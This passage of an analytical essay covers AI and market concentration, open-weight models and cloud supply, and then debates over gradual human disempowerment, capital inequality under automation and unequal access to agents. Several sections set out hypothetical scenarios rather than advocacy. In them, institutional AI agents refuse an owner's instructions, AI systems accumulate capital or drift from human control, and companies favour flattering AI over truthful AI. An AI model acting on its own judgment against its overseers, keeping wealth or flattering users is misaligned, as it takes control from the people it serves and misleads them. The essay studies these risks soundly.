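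In the reply to Harari that the Presidencia de la Nación published, Milei relied on a simpler argument, that easier entry makes firms smaller. Cheap entry does threaten a large firm that overcharges, but it affects the number of firms much more directly than it affects the largest firm's market share. Suppose ten delivery companies each have sales of $10 million. Later, one has sales of $60 million and 400 newcomers have $100,000 each. The average firm has shrunk from $10 million to about $250,000, as Milei predicts, but the largest firm's share of the market has risen from 10% to 60%. Demirer and colleagues found that a surge of new apps in four marketplaces brought no increase in total use, which suggests that many newcomers may stay tiny.

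Small firms can also get the benefits of coordination without merging. Goldfarb's examples are Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide payments, logistics and analysis to millions of sellers who make their own business decisions. These sellers still depend on the platform, which can raise its fees or change its rankings. Shahidi and colleagues expect customers to face a similar choice with agents. A customer's own agent can compare several platforms, while a platform's agent may work better there but steer the customer towards whatever suits the platform.

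### Open-weight models as a limit on developers

Goldfarb thinks much depends on whether many people or only a few can get powerful AI. Competition between developers would help more people get it, and so would open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines.

An open-weight model limits what developers can charge even if most customers never use it. Say that dispatching the company's vans with such a model costs $1,000 a month in compute, and that a developer's better model would save the company another $400. The developer can't charge more than $1,400. Without the open-weight model, it could charge nearly as much as the human dispatchers used to cost, perhaps $12,000. Both the company and its smaller rivals would gain from the lower price. (These figures are invented too.)

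A downloaded model also can't be withdrawn, so the company could keep using it after a quarrel with the developer. But the company would still need chips to run it, and most small firms would rent them from a cloud provider. Developers could also stop releasing new open versions, and the existing ones would then hold prices down less as the newest models pulled ahead. Open-weight models therefore weaken the developers' hold on the economy much more than they weaken the hold of the firms that own the computers.

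### Concentration among firms that use AI

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They cite the history of American retailing, where the four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger. Nearly all of this happened before AI agents existed, so it is stronger evidence about the effects of computers in general than about those of AI.

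More recent data supports the model less well. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) estimated AI use in nearly 90 American industries from the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where that share grew faster also became more concentrated. In an industry one standard deviation above the average in AI growth, the leading firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more than in an average industry. Between 2019 and 2025, when AI spread much faster, that difference was only 0.1 of a percentage point.

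Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first. As AI gets cheaper, these firms use more of it and take customers from everyone else, but more small firms also adopt it and win some of those customers back. Concentration rises until about 15% of firms use AI, and then falls. They put current American adoption at about 18%, so they expect concentration to decline. The turning point is only a rough estimate because it depends on a dozen assumed values. The concentration data also leaves out most small firms, since it covers companies listed on the stock market.

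Customers may not have gained much from this. In both periods, industries with faster AI growth also had faster growth in markups, the gap between prices and costs. The average markup can rise even as the leading firm loses market share, if cheaper AI lowers costs and firms keep part of the saving.

Surveys consistently find that large firms are ahead in using AI, but their estimates of how many firms use it differ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that workers use AI in 23% of American firms. Those firms have 41% of all employees, so they must be larger than average. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 executives, found that more than half of the firms had invested in AI but that many smaller ones were only beginning. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero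 and colleagues, 2026) found that around 70% of firms in four rich countries use AI, and that use is especially common among younger and more productive firms. Young firms are usually small, so this last result gives Goldfarb some support.

Small firms are also catching up in relative terms, though they remain far behind large ones. According to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, the share of firms advertising for AI skills quadrupled in six years among the smallest third of firms, from 0.3% to 1.3%, and doubled among the largest third.

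So the predicted rise in concentration isn't visible in recent data on AI use. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the model describes AI that can record most of what local managers know, and today's use falls well short of that. Bonney and colleagues found that 65% of the firms whose workers use AI limit it to three tasks or fewer, and the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. The most direct test would be to check whether firms that adopt AI take decisions away from their local managers, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list as research still to do.

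Researchers will also have to choose how to measure firm size in future tests. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown more in sales than in staff, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts one-employee companies worth a billion dollars. Goldfarb notes that such a company could count as extreme centralisation or extreme decentralisation. By headcount it would be the smallest possible firm, but its owner would control a great deal of capital without needing anyone else's labour.

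### Concentration among firms that supply AI

The firms that supply AI are far more concentrated than the firms that use it. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers buy. Google and Amazon design their own, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced chips for all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply the models behind most agent products. Google therefore competes in chips, cloud services and models.

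These leaders can still lose market share. In the third quarter, cloud spending reached $168 billion, Amazon's share was three percentage points lower than a year earlier, and Google's was three points higher, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX entered the ten largest providers for the first time. But the competition is mostly among companies that were already enormous. A newcomer needs billions of dollars' worth of chips before it has any customers, so agents that make it cheap to open a shop do little to help anyone start a cloud company.

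Shahidi and colleagues think this concentration could spread to the market for agents. Training a large model has a huge fixed cost, while a firm that adapts someone else's model pays mainly for what it uses. If the best agents come only from firms that train their own models, agents will have about as few suppliers as models do. If adapted models do just as well, many more firms can compete, but each will still need a developer willing to sell to it.

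A city could then have 400 delivery companies whose dispatching agents all came from three developers. Customers would have plenty of choice, and the companies would be safe from a sudden price rise by their developer as long as they could switch easily. Replacing a model is much easier than moving a depot, but it gets harder once one developer's system holds years of a company's records. A developer that served a third of the companies would also see how a third of the city's parcels moved, which is the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought no single mind could have.

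## Who would hold the power: a few owners, the public, or no human

If three developers supplied the agents for every delivery company in a city, people would still own those developers and a government could still regulate them. So power might end up with a few owners, or with the public if voters kept control of the government. Some researchers expect owners and governments to lose control too, even if no AI system tries to seize it.

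### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six claims:

1. The economy, the state and culture broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because all three need human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, people lose both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what people want.
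4. Where harmful behaviour already pays, AI will be better at it. A delivery company that profits from hidden fees will hide them more cleverly.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may even struggle to survive.

All of this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, because companies replace staff to save money and governments replace officials to keep up with rival countries.

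Culture here means beliefs, customs, art and media. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea no matter how much harm it did.

The third claim is less certain than the second. A government that no longer needs its citizens may keep protecting them out of habit, law or conviction. Kulveit and colleagues expect these motives to fade, because those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't.

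*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Elections could continue under those conditions without changing anything important. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long plateau would give people time to adapt.

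### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but control less and less of what the economy produces and the government does. Growth figures would look excellent, which could hide this loss of control. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by statistical measures.

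People could end up worse off even as their incomes rise if AI systems need the same land and energy as they do. In an invented example, a family has an income of $3,000 a month and spends half of it on rent, food and power. Its income doubles to $6,000, but data centres and robot factories push up the price of those essentials fivefold, to $7,500. The family can no longer afford them, even though films and medical advice have become almost free. A government could reserve land and energy for households, if it still had a reason to.

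### How weakness in one check spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and public opinion can do harm as easily as good. The state could rescue workers who lost their wages, and public opinion could restrain a careless state, but companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. A delivery company with large profits and no staff could lobby for looser safety rules, which would then increase its profits.

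The government could tax the company to pay its former couriers an income they can live on, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depends on their work. This is the intelligence curse again. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early essay on that idea, warned that AI would entrench existing powers further. Voters could demand more direct control over the government, but that would leave it more exposed to whoever shapes voters' opinions, and by then that might be AI systems.

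The same links could protect people instead. If the economy, the state and culture all serve people fairly well now, each could help keep the others that way. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would work, because all three have incentives to adopt AI at the same time. Firms want lower costs, states fear falling behind, and some people prefer an AI companion to a human one. There may be none left that serves people well enough to correct the others.

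### Davidson's objection

The AI researcher Tom Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes based on a couple of days with the paper, he argues that a few humans would probably hold power, unless AI is misaligned.

When machines do all the work, wages disappear, but the income goes to the people who own the machines. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition would push their pay down towards their running costs, as with the self-sovereign agents described earlier. If they earned more, governments could tax them at over 50% and give the money to people.

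Davidson also doubts that the people at the top would lose their power if AI is aligned. A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies, and each could ask a truthful AI adviser where events are heading. They would have strong reasons to prevent their own loss of power, and they are few enough to make a deal. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

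Davidson also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. And if the problem develops gradually, people can respond as it appears, with AI's help.

Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers who prefer AI that flatters them. Companies gradually stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings. The few people who insist on the truth use less AI and start fewer businesses, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still thinks it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to questions they can't check.

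### Whom an institution's agents would serve

Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In the discussion under Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that people could still lose power if AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicting wishes reasonably well. Only much more ambitious alignment, such as making AI act on what humanity as a whole would want, would rule this out.

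Kulveit expects institutions to use AI that serves the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Suppose the delivery company's agents have instructions to protect the company, and one of its two owners wants to give half the profits to the former couriers. The agents could follow their instructions and refuse, because the gift would endanger the company's loans.

A government would face a harder version of this choice. Kulveit argues that if its AI served the state as an institution, officials would end up merely approving the AI's decisions. If the AI served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

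Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. An AI loyal to the state should also pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. The answer to Davidson's question depends on how easily someone can change the agents' instructions. If the delivery company's owners can change the instructions with a vote, they are in charge, however much they rely on the agents' advice. If they also need approval from a lender, an insurer and a regulator, and the agents at all three object, the owners are in charge only in name.

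### Whether competition punishes people who keep control

One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a leader accepting a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which the leader's AI can do as it pleases. Once some leaders accept such deals, others have to follow or fall behind.

Davidson answers that an owner can compete by letting a loyal AI make money without supervision. The owner gives up checking the AI's work but keeps the proceeds. On this view, competition would take wealth away from people only if loyal AI were more expensive or less capable than the alternative, which the co-author expects it to be.

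The size of the disadvantage therefore matters a great deal. Suppose two firms start out equal, and the careless one grows by 20% a year. If the careful firm grows by 18% a year, it will be half the careless firm's size after about 41 years, which leaves time for new laws. If it grows by only 10%, that will happen after about 8 years. Nobody has good estimates of this gap for future AI.

Governments could agree to forbid the careless approach, but each would want to check that the others' AI complied with the agreement. Davidson says checking could require inspecting another country's code and training data, which that country might refuse to show for fear of losing its lead. Even if all the leaders wanted a deal, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains from it.

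### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show that formal power can outlast real power. The tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. The office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

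A commenter objected that kings didn't lose power in a slow, unnoticed process. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II lost his throne, American colonists fought their way out of British rule, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to the others. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere.

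The same commenter saw a better parallel in culture. Most of the best writers were commoners, and the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though his ideas threatened it. AI systems that wrote most of the world's entertainment might likewise persuade people to give up power. But the court had few defenders as witty as Voltaire to read instead. If AI makes good writing easy to produce, a group with 1% of the resources might produce equally engaging arguments for human control.

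The example of the kings shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power. It is weaker evidence that all humans could lose power, because the kings lost theirs to other people, who had their own armies, money and demands.

### Whether owning capital protects people

Shares are useful only if someone enforces their owners' claims. Kulveit argues that people without wages would depend on the state much more than they do now, and Davidson replies that property already depends on it completely. Both are right, but workers who lose their savings today can still earn wages. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would be like a pensioner, who may go hungry after losing a pension.

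Kulveit and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that people could lose control of capital even if nobody stole it. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital, mainly land, and dominated politics. Industrialists overtook them within two centuries because the best new investments were in factories and railways, which landowners understood poorly. Founders could also start with a small loan and reinvest their profits, so they often needed little of the aristocrats' money.

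An aristocrat could in theory have bought a share of every new business, as an index fund buys a share of every large company. But such funds miss most new firms, which may produce most of the growth. Millidge therefore thinks human investors would miss some of the gains from AI, and that even small losses would add up.

Suppose people own all the capital at first, but AI systems end up with 10% of people's remaining share in each round of investment. After n rounds, people own 0.9^n of the total, which is less than half after seven. If total capital also doubles each round, people are about 61 times richer by then, so their disempowerment would be relative, without any absolute loss.

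A tax could stop the decline. If governments took 5% of the AI systems' capital each round and gave it to people, the human share would level off at one third, because people would then lose 10% of one third and regain 5% of two thirds, which are equal amounts. But this again depends on a state that can collect the tax and is still willing to.

The wealth the aristocrats lost went to other people, so this history is better evidence that new fortunes replace old ones than that capital leaves human hands. Industrialists could also legally keep their profits, while AI agents can't yet own anything. Millidge adds that shareholders often have little control over managers who know the business better. AI managers could weaken that control further, until people owned companies they couldn't direct, even if the law stayed the same.

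Davidson expects people to protect themselves by having AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists do today. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. But such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules would mainly help the humans who are allowed to invest. The co-author suggested that AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and multiply their advantage. It is hard to see why their advantage would grow faster than that of human insiders with the same access and AI of their own. The limits on who can invest therefore support Davidson's prediction that power will go to a few people.

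### Inequality under full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask how unequal people could become. They start from Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past. As capital accumulates, each extra unit earns less, while workers become more valuable because each has more equipment. For example, a company with forty couriers gains little from having a hundred vans. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. That difficulty limits how much inequality can grow through saving alone.

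Full automation would remove that limit, because self-driving vans stay useful however few couriers there are. Almost all income would then go to the owners of capital, as it does in the long run in Restrepo's model. Small differences in saving and returns would also compound, with nothing to offset them.

Suppose a household and a founder each start with $100,000. The household earns 15% a year and spends a third of that, so its wealth grows by 10% a year. The founder earns 20% and reinvests all of it. After 50 years, the household has about $12 million and the founder about $910 million. The household is far richer than before, but the founder, who started level with it, now has 78 times as much. (The rates are invented, and high because Trammell and Patel expect high returns in an automated economy.)

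They use the Gini coefficient to show how large the change could be.

| What the Gini coefficient measures | Value |
|---|---|
| American income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Income in the most unequal country on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| American wealth | 0.75 |
| American ownership of publicly traded shares | probably well over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, if everyone saved and earned at the same rate | perhaps 0.95 |

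If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect it to become even more unequal. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and cheap houses do little to help an automated economy grow. The richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. The fastest-growing companies may not sell shares to the public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

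Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their workers more productive. Oil or minerals would help a few of them, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital, or something close to it, could prevent extreme inequality. Redistribution would in one way be easier than now, because robots don't need high pay to make them work hard. But capital could leave a high-tax country faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its taxes, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if returns were 5%, but in less than a year if they were 100%. The country that attracted the most capital might also grow too powerful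 for the others to punish.

### What the inequality forecast takes for granted

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts in *Dos Capital* that extreme inequality follows from the assumptions of the essay he is responding to, but thinks those assumptions leave out the main problem. He argues that the scenario requires people to survive, remain the main owners of capital and keep making sensible investment decisions among AI systems far cleverer than they are. It also requires everyone to keep respecting property rights, even if one person claims a galaxy. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the essay treats charitable trusts as possible long-term owners of capital but not AI systems. A trust whose AI agents had orders to reinvest everything would come close to being both kinds of owner.

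The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also finds it odd that such capable AI would stay under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on those laws to writing an ownership claim in crayon and waving it at the sea.

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026), Kulveit argues more broadly that economists change a few numbers in their models and assume that the institutions behind them stay the same. A property right is often an entry in a database that a state or company runs, so a forecast about property is also a forecast about who governs. Models usually count spending as consumption only if it serves people, but AI systems with their own capital and goals could become consumers too. People's wishes may not stay fixed either, since very capable AI might change what adults want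 as easily as parents change what a five-year-old wants.

Kulveit calculates that if an economic forecast needs ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. This is right if the assumptions are independent, but many of them would probably hold or fail together. If courts survive, for instance, property, contracts and taxes may survive too. If the ten could be reduced to two, that AI does what people want and that institutions last, the chance would be 36%. That is still low for a forecast, but high enough to make the scenario worth studying.

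The essay sets out only to explore what follows if AI brings about an economy like Piketty's, so some of these critics attack a prediction it doesn't quite make. Patel went further when he shared it, writing that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality". Kulveit complains in general that people turn careful models into confident forecasts when they summarise them.

In discussing whether democracy would last, Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some political power even if nobody needed their work, because the ability to do damage is also a source of power. Kulveit replied that violence threatens people more than machines. A state that feared its own population would also have a reason to control people more tightly. His objection seems right, and if so, there would be little to enforce the worldwide tax that Trammell and Patel hope for.

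Some economists object to the reasoning within the scenario. Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) disputes the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that a worldwide capital tax is essentially the only remedy. Tom Holden argues that differences in what people consume matter more than differences in what they own, which favours a tax on consumption. Mowshowitz would be happy for other people to own galaxies if he were a thousand times richer himself, but worries that they would turn their wealth into political power. Trammell and Patel cite the same concern as a reason to redistribute capital itself as well as the income from it.

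### Unequal access to agents

People could also have very unequal access to agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) looks at whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. These advantages multiply. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of finding a profitable gap in the market. Someone with one agent finds a gap about every hundred days, while a fund with 500 finds about five a day. If the individual's agent became twice as good, it would still take about fifty days to find one. The fund's lead would be smaller in practice, because copies of the same model often find the same gap.

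Agents could also reduce inequality. Cheap agents may become good enough for most tasks, and studies have found that AI tools help inexperienced workers most. Sharp and colleagues warn that this levelling effect may disappear once agents do the whole job without the worker.

One proposal is to study "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to a certain level of help from AI agents. A government could provide a public agent or subsidise private ones, with a legal duty to act only in the user's interest. Such an agent could help a former courier claim benefits or compare investments, though the courier would still need some capital to invest. But if the government chose one supplier for everyone, it would increase that supplier's market power.

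### Cowen's case for lasting checks and balances

The economist Tyler Cowen calls the gradual disempowerment paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen, but isn't convinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. Nobody chose the direction of past economic or cultural change, so losing control of it may be a smaller change than it sounds. He also expects ownership of AI to stay widely spread, because developers can copy good models cheaply.

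Cowen points out that one person has almost no power against a society that unites to exploit them, yet societies rarely do this to anyone except serious criminals. AI systems would also have to unite against people, and he thinks Chinese and American systems are unlikely to cooperate much. He therefore considers "checks and balances forever" more likely.

This is a good reply to fears of a worldwide AI conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without one. Each delivery company saves money by replacing its couriers, so the companies don't need to conspire. The lone individual is also safe partly because the same laws protect people whose work others need, and that protection might weaken if nobody's work were needed. Cowen's argument about ownership is stronger. If millions of people own capable AI, a single group, human or not, would find it much harder to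 take control.

### Early signs of each outcome

The labour share alone won't show who is gaining power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and how hard laws are for people to understand. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself without human work. Such a measure would help show when the change happens, but not who benefits.

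Some warning signs could appear while people still do most of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less and less, important decisions could increasingly depart from what people want, even with a person signing each one.

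The best way to tell rule by a few owners from rule by no human is to see what happens when an owner overrules an agent. The delivery company's owners have power if they can stop an expansion and take out the profits, even if they seldom do so, but not if lenders, contracts and rivals make every such attempt ruinous. Counting how often owners intervene could mislead, since a satisfied owner and a powerless one may both leave the agents alone.

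Of the three outcomes, public control depends most on timing. Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Giving people shares is also a matter of timing, because voters can demand them most effectively while the economy still needs their work. The outcomes could also follow one another, if a few owners took power from the public and later lost it to their own institutions.

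| Who holds the power | What it requires | What people would see early |
|---|---|---|
| A few owners | Agents obey their owners, courts protect large fortunes, and governments can't or won't redistribute them | The best investments stay closed to most people, a few owners receive a growing share of income, and their orders still change what agents do |
| The public | Agents obey people, voters keep real control of governments, and capital becomes widely owned or heavily taxed before workers lose their leverage | Households own more AI capital directly, countries enforce shared tax rules, and elections still change AI policy |
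| No human | Agents keep wealth for themselves or serve institutions that nobody can redirect, and competitors that keep people in charge lose | Agents spend more without approval, owners fail when they try to overrule them, and officials can't judge decisions without more AI |
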